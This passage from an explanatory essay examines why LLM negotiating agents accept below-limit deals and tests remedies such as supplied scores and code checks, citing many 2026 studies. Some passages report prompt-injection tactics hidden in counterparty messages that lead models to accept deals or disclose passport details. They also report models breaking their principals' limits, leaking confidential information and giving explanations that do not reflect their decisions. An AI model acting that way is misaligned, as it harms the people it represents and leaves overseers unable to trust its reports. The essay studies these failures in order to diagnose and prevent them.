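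Other studies disagree about when a decision forms. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models typically settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, often in a single step, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. *Why2Speak* (2026), which examined a model that could act or abstain, found that the decision usually formed after the halfway point of the reasoning.

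Difficulty may explain some of the difference. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard questions with several steps, the reasoning looked more genuine. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

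The sums in a model's explanation may be more trustworthy than the motives it gives. A model that can't add five payoffs without writing them down has to rely on its written sum, so a wrong total probably affected how it judged the deal. But it can yield without writing "for the sake of the relationship". This argument is weaker for a model that can score the offer without writing out the calculation.

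The experimenter can test an explanation by editing it, if it comes before the decision. Suppose the supplier's model writes that the offer is worth 57 and accepts in 19 of 20 reruns from that point. The experimenter changes the delivery points from 12 to 8 and the total from 57 to 53, removes the claim that the offer clears the limit, and reruns the decision. If the model now accepts 3 times in 20, the wrong total was leading it to accept. If it still accepts 18 times, the total probably mattered little.

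The experimenter can test a motive the same way, by deleting the sentence about the relationship and checking whether the model still accepts. If it does, the sentence was not necessary for the decision, although the model could have formed the same motive from the rest of the conversation. *Committed Before Reasoning* cites tests by Lanham and colleagues in which models often reached the same answer after the researchers corrupted or cut short the models' reasoning. If changing the explanation does not change the decision, the explanation is weak evidence of the cause, and the acceptance belongs with those that have no stated value.

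## Supplying the correct score, or enforcing the limit in code

The fifth step is to show the model the offer's true score and the walk-away point before it decides. If the model accepted the 53-point offer because it thought the offer was worth 57, it should now refuse. If it had another reason, it will probably accept again. Unlike the coding of explanations, this test works even when the model gives no reason or a misleading one.

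### What changes when the score is right

When the supplier's model had to score 200 below-limit offers itself, it accepted 30 of them. The experimenter then uses code to replace the model's score with the true one in the same 200 saved conversations. The limit appears in both versions, so the drop in acceptances can't come from a reminder of the limit.

Suppose the model accepts 12 offers when it is given the correct score, down from 30. About 18 of the original acceptances then depended on the model not having that score. With 200 offers in each version, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is about 6 to 30.

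The estimate of 18 is lower than the 21 acceptances in which the model had overstated the score, because some of those errors did not change the decision. In the other nine acceptances, the model gave a score under 55, so there was no inflated total to correct. If all nine recur when the correct score is displayed, the model would have accepted three of the 21 deals even without the error. If the display prevents some of the nine, that number is higher than three.

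The result also shows that errors had caused about 19 of the acceptances rather than none, which the reported scores alone could not establish. With correct scores, 12 acceptances remained, close to the 11 or so expected if errors had caused 19, and far from the roughly 30 expected if errors had caused none.

Rerunning only the 30 offers that the model accepted would take less compute but exaggerate the effect of supplying the score. A model that accepts an offer half the time will refuse it in about half of the reruns even if nothing has changed. The experimenter should either rerun all 200 offers or rerun the 30 both with and without the supplied score.

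Supplying the correct score can also separate the slack k from the systematic overestimate μ. In the earlier example, the acceptances showed only that the two added up to 6. A model given the true score has no scoring error, so it accepts whenever S ≥ τ − k. If it accepts half of the 53-point offers, k is 55 − 53 = 2 and μ was 6 − 2 = 4. A model that treats 55 as a target can show the same slack of 2, so the experimenter still has to ask what the supplier receives without a deal.

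Offers above the limit also help test whether displaying the correct score removes the model's calculation errors or only makes it stricter. A model with unbiased errors and σ = 4 refuses 31% of 57-point offers in the last round. Correct scores should end those refusals. If the display only made the model stricter, it would refuse more of these offers.

A correct number helps only if the model uses it. *TERMS-Bench* gave models the exact probabilities, given the talks so far, of the other side's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. This closed 1% of the gap to a computed reference strategy for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Grok 4.20, while GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the information than without it. A single score is much easier to use than a set of probabilities, but the experimenter can check whether the model uses it by displaying a false score of 57 in some copies. If acceptances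 don't rise, the model is ignoring the display, and the test with the true score is weak evidence about why it accepts bad deals.

### A calculator, a score or a verdict

The experimenter can give the model more or less help, and each form of help leaves it different work to do. The results for the supplier's model might look like this.

| Help | What the model still has to do | Offers accepted, out of 200 |
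|---|---|---|
| None | Look up the points, add them, compare the total with 55 and decide | 30 |
| A calculator it may call | Choose to use it, enter the right points, compare and decide | 23 |
| A displayed score: "53 points" | Compare and decide | 12 |
| A displayed verdict: "53 points, 2 below your limit" | Decide | 3 |

The calculator's effect here is small enough to be due to chance. It prevents addition errors, which current models seldom make, but it doesn't correct misread scores. If the model misreads the delivery score and enters 12 points, the calculator returns 57. Its log is still useful, because an entry of 22 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 9 shows which row the model misread.

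The verdict stops nine more acceptances than the score does, but those nine aren't necessarily calculation errors. In some, the model may have compared the score with its limit incorrectly, which the verdict corrects. In others, it may have correctly identified 53 as too low but been ready to concede until the words "below your limit" prompted it to follow its instructions. The plain score is therefore better for diagnosis, though the verdict protects the supplier more.

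To measure the reminder's effect separately, the experimenter can display the score with a fixed sentence saying that deals under 55 are worse than no agreement. If acceptances again fall to about 3, the reminder was enough to cause the drop.

### Voters who saw what they would lose

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to a supplied-score test. One language model played three representatives in separate calls, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. They chose among four plans, including a fallback. One representative publicly requested a plan, another put a single plan to the vote, and all three voted. Under the unanimity rule, one "no" gave every group its fallback payoff.

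The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Before voting, each representative saw its own group's scores for the offer and the fallback. The requesting group's representative saw 33 for the offer and 42 for the fallback, and voted no.

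Ali ran two sets of 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. In each game, two copies of the proposer each made an offer, giving 120 offers per set. The requesting group's representative rejected every offer that would have made the group lose points, 82 in the first set and 83 in the second. All the offers that benefited everyone passed, 38 in the first set and 37 in the second, so the model wasn't simply voting no. If the votes were independent, 165 correct rejections in a row would make a true error rate above 1.8% unlikely.

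The result shows that a model can reliably refuse a loss when given the comparison, but not that the comparison was the reason, since every voter was given it. The model had also already shown that it would vote against a loss, because Ali had screened candidates on 24 decisions, 12 about which plan gave the model's group the most and 12 deciding votes. To qualify, a model needed at least 23 correct answers and had to reject all six losing offers. Qwen3-Next-80B qualified with 23, and Ali dropped a 30-billion-parameter candidate that got 22.

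The voters were also under little pressure. The only message they saw from another party was the request, which could name a plan but not argue for it. The representative facing the loss had made that request itself, and nobody tried to persuade it to vote yes. A model that rejects 33 points when nobody argues for the deal might still accept 53 from a customer who has spent ten messages appealing to their relationship.

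The main experiments used only one model. Ali had earlier run 12 games with conflicting interests on GPT-4.1, in which voters also saw a comparison of their own payoffs. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. All 15 received at least one "no" vote, so none would have passed a unanimous vote. When GPT-4.1 played under unanimity, two of 24 offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

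Ali ran a controlled test of supplied arithmetic on the proposers. In the second set of Qwen games, Ali gave both copies of the proposer the full payoff table and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain under each plan, which it could have counted from the table. With the counts, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 of 60 games to 31 of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). Both copies had the reminder, so the counts must have caused the increase.

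A supplied-score test needs this kind of control. It doesn't show that the proposers had been miscounting, though, since a proposer could have succeeded just by picking any plan marked "3". Even with the counts, they did about as well as random choice, which would succeed half the time because two of the four plans benefited everyone.

### Letting code work out the offers

Code can also calculate which offers to make. In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) built an agent on GPT-4o that uses code this way in a campsite negotiation over three packages each of food, water and firewood. Its partner was a language model with only a prompt and no tool for the arithmetic.

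The partner made two kinds of mistake. In one message, it proposed to take one package of food and leave three for the other side, although there were only three. It also accepted or proposed deals worth less to it than one already on offer. In a published example, each package of firewood was worth 5 points to the partner, water 4 and food 3. ASTRA had offered it three packages of firewood and one of water, worth 15 + 4 = 19 points. The partner instead asked for two of firewood, one of water and one of food, worth 10 + 4 + 3 = 17.

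Kwon, Hae and colleagues attribute such choices to a failure to keep track of preferences. That is plausible, but the partner argued for a "balanced distribution" in its message, so it may have given up the two points on purpose. The researchers didn't show the partner the scores of 19 and 17 and ask again, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Neither deal was below the limit, since the published averages imply that reaching no agreement was worth 5 points.

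ASTRA leaves the sums to a solver, a program that searches for the best allocation under given constraints. The solver looks for the whole numbers of packages that maximise

Sₐ + (1 − λ)Sₚ

where Sₐ is ASTRA's own score, Sₚ is its estimate of the partner's score and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, only ASTRA's own score counts. The language model chooses λ and a cap on Sₐ according to how the partner has been behaving. The code also requires Sₐ to be at least 10 and Sₚ at least 5.

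In one negotiation, the model set λ to 0.3 and the cap to 30. Taking all the food and water would give ASTRA 27 points and the partner 15, for a value of 27 + 0.7 × 15 = 37.5, the highest available. The solver also runs with nearby settings to produce several candidate offers. The language model then rates how likely the partner is to accept each one and how well it fits a negotiating tactic. In this case, ASTRA offered a package worth 26 points to itself and 14 to the partner.

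This division of labour rules out some errors. Whatever the language model chooses, the solver can't allocate a fourth package of food or produce an offer worth 9 points to ASTRA. The estimate of the partner's score can still be wrong, because it depends on preferences inferred from the conversation.

| | With the ASTRA procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average score in agreements | 24.31 | 20.75 |
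| Games without a deal | 16% | 4% |
| Agent's average score over all games | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Partner's average score over all games | 12.98 | 16.36 |

The gain of 3.56 points per agreement shrinks to 1.10 once failed talks are included, and the two sides together ended up with less. The comparison can't isolate the effect of correct arithmetic, because the procedure also changes how the agent picks its tactics.

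### Blocking below-limit deals

The simplest remedy is a code check between the model and the other side. When the supplier's model sends "accept", the code computes the current offer's score, 53, and blocks the acceptance because that is worse than no agreement. It does so whatever the model's reason for accepting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* calls automated profit verification a necessary guardrail for weaker models.

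The code should take the terms from the customer's recorded offer, not from the model's summary, which may be out of date. It must also detect acceptances reliably. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, reread three negotiations that their program had recorded as failures and found that two had ended in clear agreement. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, but the program detected the word only on a line of its own. Code with the same fault could fail to block a bad acceptance.

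*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on a model selling to 50 simulated buyers who used difficult tactics. The seller's lowest permitted price was 90 and the buyer's highest was 120. The table gives the results for Qwen-plus. Violations include prices under 90, prices above the buyer's maximum, and breaches of privacy rules.

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation |
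|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules stated in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Code enforces the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Code blocks every violation | 0% | 60% |
| Code blocks and replaces the violating move | 0% | 94% |

Stating the rules in the prompt didn't help, but code that enforced them stopped every violation it was written to detect. Blocking violations alone still lost many deals that both sides could have made. Erdogan and colleagues' safeguard had the same drawback, since a blocked acceptance left both sides with nothing.

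Replacing the blocked move saved most of these deals and cut the average negotiation from 8.5 rounds to 3.1. But Shi and colleagues' code replaced any price below 90 with exactly 90, where the seller gains nothing over walking away. For the supplier, that would mean a 55-point deal. Returning the blocked acceptance to the model with the true score and asking for a counteroffer would still allow the 57-point package with six-week delivery.

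A retry works only if the model can respond to the correction. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament of freight negotiations in which a small DeepSeek model tried to accept when no current offer met its limit. The software rejected the acceptance, and the model made a valid offer instead. On its next turn, the model sent the same wrongly formatted acceptance three times, and the software ended the negotiation.

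### Whether the cause still matters

If code can stop every below-limit deal, a company can prevent those deals without knowing why its agent accepts them. A company with a reliable payoff table should install the check before it looks for the cause, because the check takes little work and diagnosis takes hundreds of runs.

However, the check doesn't stop the model from refusing good deals. Suppose there are 100 final-round offers worth 53 points and 100 worth 57. A model with unbiased scoring errors (σ = 4) and no slack accepts 31 of the first group and refuses 31 of the second, losing 2 points each time. A model with a slack of 6 and no scoring errors accepts all 200.

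| Points lost over 200 offers | No help | Block only | Supplied score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors (σ = 4) | 124 | 62 | 0 |
| Willing concessions (k = 6) | 200 | 0 | 200 |

For the model that miscalculates, enforcing the limit in code recovers only half of the loss. Supplying the correct score recovers all of it, but doesn't help the model that willingly concedes. A company could use both remedies without knowing the cause, and this would be sensible if exact scores were available.

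Neither remedy stops a model from conceding too much in a deal that is still above its limit. If the customer would have agreed to a package worth 70 points to the supplier and the model settles for 56, the supplier loses 14 points and the check doesn't block the deal. The supplier loses the same total from seven acceptances at 53, each 2 points below the limit.

Losses of this kind are common among models that stay within their limits. In *TERMS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reached a deal in over 99% of the negotiations where one was possible, and neither ever broke its limit, but Claude captured 69% of the available gains and GPT-5.4 captured 53%. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the most capable models signed no loss-making contracts, but the Qwen flagship kept 27% of the gains when it sold to models from other companies.

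The same thing happened in the freight tournament, where code enforced the limits. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine language models with three conventional negotiating programs. When buying transport, Llama 3.1 8B got a deal every time but averaged only $549 in profit, while the programs averaged $1,118 to $1,163. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged $1,264, so low profits aren't inherent to language models. Across both roles, however, the language models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better.

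Sometimes the limit is so low that a check would rarely be needed. In an example from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a simulated user approves a 21-point deal partly because it is far above the 5 points for no deal. Models can also weaken their position without making a bad offer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini revealed their reservation prices early in a negotiation where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides.

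Code can't simply forbid concessions above the limit, because negotiators have to make some to reach a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao's checking program rejects messages that break a firm rule, but it only flags an offer that is worse for the agent than its last one, then passes it on. They write that the flag may indicate "confusion or unintended concession", so it doesn't distinguish between the two causes. A confused agent needs correct scores, while an agent that concedes too readily may need a different bargaining strategy or a different model.

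A model's concessions below its limit are only a weak guide to how it bargains above the limit. In *TERMS-Bench*, GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes broke its limit when no deal was possible, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. A company that finds its agent willingly accepting 53 points has reason to examine the agent's deals above the limit, but it can't assume that those are poor too.

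The case for blocking is weakest when nobody can write down an exact payoff table. The buyer's prompt in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) gives a formula that depends on the seller's cost and on how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted. If the cost is unknown, the model has to estimate it. Code can evaluate the formula, but a wrong estimate could make the limit let through a bad deal or block a good one. Similarly, if the customer's goodwill is worth something to the supplier, a check based on the original table could wrongly block the 53-point offer.

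In such cases, code can still enforce limits on individual terms, such as a minimum price, and send doubtful packages to a person. That person needs to know whether the agent tends to misread terms, in which case they should check its figures, or to give in, in which case they should question its judgement that a concession was worthwhile.

A company that blocks below-limit deals in code should log every blocked acceptance, along with the score and explanation the model gave. The block doesn't fix whatever leads the model to accept these deals, so without a log nobody will notice if a new version tries to accept more of them.

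## Varying the difficulty of the sum and the pressure to agree

Supplying the score shows how many bad acceptances depend on the model's own arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the rest, so the sixth step also varies the pressure to agree. Each below-limit offer appears in four versions: with the true score, with an appeal from the customer, with both, and with neither. All four state the limit of 55 and what the supplier receives if there is no deal.

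In the versions with pressure, the customer might add that the two companies have worked together for years and that it would be a shame to fall out over a warranty. The other versions need a neutral passage of the same length, such as directions to the customer's warehouse, because extra text can lower a model's accuracy whatever its topic. The appeal must also leave the payoffs unchanged, so the customer can't threaten to cancel its other orders.

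### Four versions of the same offer

Suppose the experimenter runs 400 below-limit offers in all four versions. The table gives the share the model accepts, with differences in percentage points (pp).

| | No pressure | Pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score supplied | 8% | 15% | +7 pp |
| Score supplied | 1% | 6% | +5 pp |
| Effect of the score | −7 pp | −9 pp | |

Supplying the score lowers the acceptance rate by an average of (7 + 9)/2 = 8 percentage points. This supports calculation error as a cause, including cases where the model skipped the sum and assumed the offer was good enough. The drop from 8% to 1% is the cleanest figure because neither version includes an appeal from the customer.

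Pressure raises the rate by an average of (7 + 5)/2 = 6 percentage points. The rise from 1% to 6% is the best evidence of willing concessions, because a wrong total can't explain why a model accepts after reading the correct score. With 400 offers in each version, the 95% confidence interval for this rise is about 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The appeal could also have led the model to treat 55 as a target, which the question about no agreement would reveal. The rise from 8% to 15% is weaker evidence of concession, because the appeal might have disrupted the model's arithmetic.

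The 1% that remains with the score and without pressure could consist of execution slips, misread instructions or concessions that the model makes unprompted.

The interaction measures whether pressure has a different effect when the model has the score:

(15 − 8) − (6 − 1) = 2 percentage points

With 400 offers per version, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 7, so the data don't show an interaction. An 80% chance of detecting one this small would require about 5,200 offers per version. The interaction's direction also depends on the scale, because pressure adds more percentage points without the score but multiplies the rate by more with it (6, compared with 1.9 without). Reporting all four rates is therefore better than reporting the interaction alone.

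Even a large interaction between difficulty and pressure wouldn't prove that pressure causes calculation errors. Suppose a model receives a 49-point offer and its scoring errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Without pressure, it accepts only if it overestimates the offer by at least 6 points, which happens 7% of the time. If pressure makes it willing to give up 2 points but doesn't change its arithmetic, an overestimate of 4 points is enough, and the acceptance rate rises to 16%. When the model sees the true score, it refuses in both cases, because the offer is 6 points below its limit and it will give up at most 2.

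| 49-point offer | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No score supplied | 7% | 16% |
| Score supplied | 0% | 0% |

An experimenter might wrongly conclude from these figures that pressure had made the model's arithmetic worse and that the model never concedes. Adding offers of 53 or 54 points would reveal the model's willingness to give up 2 points even with the score displayed. Asking for the score in separate copies, with and without the appeal, would show whether the appeal had made the errors worse.

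### Making the sum harder

The experimenter can also vary the difficulty of the sum without changing the offer's value, for example by splitting each row of the payoff table into two. The 22 points for a price of $46 might become 15 for the base price and 7 for the volume discount. With every row split this way, the model has to find and add ten numbers, but the offer is still worth 53 points.

If each row contributes the same amount of independent random error, doubling the rows multiplies the standard deviation by √2, from 4 to about 5.7. The table gives the acceptance rates for a model that makes unbiased errors and never concedes.

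| True score | Five rows | Ten rows |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 31% | 36% |
| 49 | 7% | 14% |
| 45 | 0.6% | 4% |

For offers just below the limit, the harder sum makes little difference, because even small errors were enough to make a model accept. For offers further below, it at least doubles the acceptance rate. A test of the sum's difficulty therefore needs some offers well below the limit. A model that scores every deal correctly and is willing to give up 6 points would accept offers worth 53 and 49 points and refuse one worth 45 with either table.

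Giving the model the correct score should remove the effect of the sum's difficulty. If the model still accepts more bad offers with the ten-row table than with a shorter one, the longer table must be affecting it in another way, perhaps by making the limit easier to overlook.

### Contracts with uncertain demand

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides such a comparison, because its buyers had a harder sum to do than its sellers. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves 240 times over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make and sold at retail for $60. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree, and the prompts forbade them to accept a negative profit.

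The seller had to multiply the quantity by 30 and subtract the result from the payment. The buyer had to estimate how many units it would sell when demand was uncertain. Suppose it ordered 40 units and demand averaged 40, with a standard deviation of 10. It would sell fewer than 40 units when demand was low but could never sell more than 40, so it could expect to sell about 36. At $60 per unit, its expected revenue would be $2,160.63, rather than the $2,400 it would earn by selling all 40.

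At least one side lost money in 138 of the 2,136 agreements, or 6.5%. The rate was 19.2% for the baseline models (the oldest or weakest of each company's three), 0.6% for the mid-tier models and 0.0% for the flagships.

| Model | Tier | Loss-making agreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 20.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Baseline | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-tier | 1.7% |
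| The other five | Mid-tier and flagship | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only two models without built-in reasoning, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier, did far better. Calculation errors would explain this gap, since written working helps with sums, but the two models were also the earliest in the study, and reasoning may also help a model remember a rule or resist a bad offer. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 5.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and zero for the flagship, which again fits both better arithmetic and better compliance.

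Buyers lost money in 5.1% of agreements and sellers in 1.4%, but most of this gap comes from one model. This makes it weaker evidence that the harder sum caused more errors. GPT-4o-mini reached about 218 agreements, and its buyers lost money in 33.9% of them, or about 74. That leaves about 35 losing buyers and 24 losing sellers among the other eight models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the losses were split evenly between the two roles.

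Buyers with low demand lost money more often than buyers with high demand (6.3% against 3.9%), although both used the same formula. Low-demand buyers stand to make less profit, so an error of the same size is more likely to turn it into a loss.

The researchers also ran the OpenAI models with a shop price of $120, which tripled the margin per unit from $30 to $90. GPT-4o-mini's rate of loss-making agreements fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. The sum was no easier, but with a wider margin a mistake was less likely to cause a loss. Concession could also explain the fall, because a negotiator with more profit to share can give up a lot and still come out ahead.

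### What the labels in that study show

The study treats miscalculation, failed checks and noncompliance as equivalent in practice because each leaves the company with a contract it had forbidden. But it also labels 109 of the 138 cases as revenue miscalculations and the other 29 as cost miscalculations.

These labels seem to record which side lost rather than what went wrong in its calculation. Buyers lost in 109 cases (5.1% of 2,136), and the remaining 29 cases match the 1.4% rate for sellers. In the study, a revenue miscalculation means that a buyer accepted a payment above its expected revenue, and a cost miscalculation means that a seller accepted a payment below its cost. A buyer that knowingly agreed to a loss would therefore fit the description of a revenue miscalculation, so the 79% to 21% split can't be used to estimate how often calculation errors caused the losses.

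The appendix on these losses quotes two transcripts, and in both the model seems to have been wrong about its profit. In one, the buyer mentioned earlier expected a small profit from paying $2,400 for 40 units. Ignoring the uncertainty in demand doesn't fully explain this mistake, because even selling all 40 units would have brought in only $2,400, leaving no profit. In the other, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this would cover its costs, which were 45 × $30 = $1,350.

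In both cases, the side that lost money had proposed the terms itself. A supplied-score test that shows the score only for incoming offers would have missed these cases. The experimenter should also score each offer the model drafts and show the model the score before sending the offer.

In the run that came closest to varying the pressure to agree, the researchers removed every mention of patience, discounting and time pressure from the prompts. Loss-making agreements among the baseline models fell from 22.4% to 16.5%. With about 170 agreements in each group, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The shorter prompt also left out a formula that reduced each side's payoff with every round, so any real improvement could have come from less pressure or from a simpler calculation.

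### Games with one price and no sum

When price is the only issue, the model only has to compare one number with its limit, so it can't make an addition error. If it still accepts deals beyond that limit, the cause must be something else, such as a wrong comparison, an outdated number, a slip or a concession.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through the 1,800 price negotiations of TERMS-Bench. Each model negotiated against a program that set its offers by fixed rules and used a language model only to put its moves into words. In 600 of the negotiations, no price was within both sides' limits. The program never went beyond its own limit, so any agreement in these negotiations meant that the model had gone beyond its limit. This happened once in 7,800 such negotiations across the 13 models.

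Attempts to break the rules were a little more common. Seven models made none, and the highest rates were 2.06% of negotiations for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 1.33% for GLM-5.1. These figures also include prices outside the permitted range and invalid moves, so the rate of limit breaches may be lower.

The wording of the other side's messages did affect the models. All 13 captured a smaller share of the available gains when the program's messages hinted at its attitude than when otherwise similar versions gave no hints. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led the models to concede too much. If so, the models conceded too much above their limits but almost never went below them.

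The same study includes a commercial version in which the model has to work out its own profit. A merchant that buys n units at price p, resells them for v each and pays c per unit for delivery and h in fixed costs earns

n(v − p − c) − h

Suppose the merchant can resell ten units at $50 each, with delivery at $8 per unit and fixed costs of $60. A price of $40 is $10 below the resale price, but the merchant would earn 10 × (50 − 40 − 8) − 60 = −$40. It has to calculate its break-even price, which is $36.

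GPT-4o-mini broke no rules in the price game, but 32.6% of the deals it closed in the commercial version lost money. The rate was similar in the supply-chain study (36.2%), where it also had to calculate its profit. Calculation error is therefore the most likely main cause of its bad deals. Reluctance to agree may partly explain why it broke no rules in the price game, since it closed only 52% of the possible deals there. But it also walked away from 66% of the commercial negotiations and still accepted losing deals in the rest. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the decisive test would be to give GPT-4o-mini its break-even price in the same commercial scenarios.

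### Changing only what the other side writes

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) varied pressure in a more controlled way. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated on behalf of a person over a single amount, such as a refund, a rent or a hospital bill. In one scenario, the model could settle a $5,450 bill for up to $2,650 on its own, had to ask before agreeing to between $2,650 and $3,600, and could never agree to more. Each of the 205 test situations appeared in seven versions, one with a cooperative counterparty and six with different tactics. Four of the tactics changed only the wording of the messages, not the rules for making offers.

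Liu counted a "loyalty breach" when a model agreed to terms worse than the person's current limit. This happened in 26% of negotiations for Qwen3.5-0.8B, 13% for Qwen3.5-2B, 6% for Gemma-4-E2B and 5% for Qwen3.5-27B. The other 13 models had rates between 1% and 4%.

These are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. Qwen3.5-0.8B reached a deal in 35% of its negotiations, so about three quarters of its deals were below the limit. For gpt-oss-20b, 4% of all negotiations works out to about one in seven of its deals.

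The published results for each tactic show the change in how often negotiations included a breach of any kind. They don't separate loyalty breaches from agreements made without the person's required approval or disclosures of private information.

| Tactic | Only the wording changes | Change in negotiations with any breach |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model hidden in a message | Yes | +16 pp |
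| Request for private information or the limit | Yes | +4 pp |
| False deadline | Yes | +1 pp |
| Invented legal or policy cap | Yes | 0 pp |
| Low opening offer and slow concessions | No | +6 pp |
| Refusal to move | No | +3 pp |

The false deadline and the invented cap are the closest to ordinary bargaining pressure, and neither had a detectable effect. However, the models revealed the person's limit slightly less often under both tactics, by 1 and 2 percentage points respectively, which could have hidden a small rise in deals below that limit. The hidden instructions had a large effect, 16 percentage points, but this figure combines disclosures with unauthorised acceptances, because some instructions asked for identity details such as a passport number and others told the model to accept.

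Changing the limit gave the most informative result about below-limit deals. In 30% of the situations, the person set a stricter limit on the third turn. Of the agreements that followed, 15% broke the new limit, and most of these (13% of the agreements) satisfied the old one.

The supplier's model could make the same mistake if the company raised its limit from 50 to 55 partway through. It would report a score of 53 correctly but accept the offer because it compared the score with the old limit. A model willing to give up 2 points would also accept 53, so the experimenter should run the offer again with the limit at 55 from the start. If the model now refuses, it was probably still using the old limit in the first run.

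Liu tested two remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist made the model write down, before every action, whether the outcome met the person's minimum, along with four other checks. Loyalty breaches fell only from 4% to 3%. A code check on binding actions reduced them to 0%. The share of negotiations in which the model got the right outcome without any breach rose from 30% to 33%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The code check could raise this share only slightly because it didn't inspect messages, and the model disclosed confidential information in more than half of its negotiations.

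The models in Liu's study broke their limits more often than those in TERMS-Bench, although neither task required arithmetic. Liu's models were mostly small and ran with reasoning switched off or at low effort, while those in TERMS-Bench ran at the highest available reasoning setting. Liu's models also had to keep track of more, including documents, permissions and changing instructions. Models that rarely break their limits in a simple price game may therefore do so more often when they have more to track, even if the negotiation is still about a single price.

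### When pressure causes the calculation error

The two-factor design treats pressure and arithmetic as separate causes, but pressure can also cause a calculation error. *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) provides an early example. Visitors at a public event were invited to buy a used car from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. The prompt included an instruction to negotiate hard and a price range of $10,000 to $50,000 for similar cars, but no firm minimum. In 41 negotiations, the average agreed price was about $21,700, and around 10% of participants paid less than $10,000.

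Telling the model that it had made a mistake was one tactic that worked. In one of the researchers' tests, the model had agreed to sell the car for $37,000. The buyer then wrote that the model was mistaken and that the buyer should receive the $37,000. The model had stated the terms correctly one message earlier, but it apologised and agreed to pay $37,000 to the buyer, who would not get the car.

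Only one participant at the event used this tactic, apparently without meaning to, and their objection was correct. The model had called $20,000 the middle of the range from $15,000 to $20,000. When the participant pointed out the error, the model corrected the figure to $17,500 and treated the correction as a reason to lower its price to match.

Other exchanges looked more like concession. One buyer offered $2,000 upfront and $100 a month for two years. The model correctly calculated the total as $4,400 and accepted, although it had recently asked for $40,000. Another buyer pasted the same complaint about a missing airbag twice, and the price fell from $3,000 to $2,000 without any new information. The prompt gave no firm minimum, so Schneider and colleagues' results can't show that any of these deals was below the model's limit.

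The supplier's customer could also send a false correction, such as "You've misread our offer, the warranty is two years", while the formal offer attached to the message still specifies three. If the model believes the message, it scores the deal at 60 instead of 53 and accepts. The transcript then shows a calculation error, but the customer's message caused it.

Adding this message to the two-factor design helps to separate it from an appeal to the relationship. The results might look like this.

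| Customer's message | No score supplied | Score supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8% | 1% |
| Appeal to the relationship | 15% | 6% |
| False correction of the terms | 22% | 2% |

The false correction adds 14 percentage points when the model calculates the score itself but only 1 when it is given the true score, so it works mainly by making the model miscalculate. The appeal adds 7 points in the first case and 5 in the second, so most of its effect remains when the model has the true score. The display should list the terms of the formal offer next to the score. Otherwise, a model that believes the customer may assume that the displayed 53 is out of date.

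Some copies should also contain true corrections. For example, if the model describes the warranty as two years and the customer correctly replies that the offer says three, the model should check the formal offer and lower its score from 60 to 53. A model that accepts true and false corrections equally often isn't checking them. Telling it to bargain harder is unlikely to help, but making it read the terms from the formal offer before each decision might.
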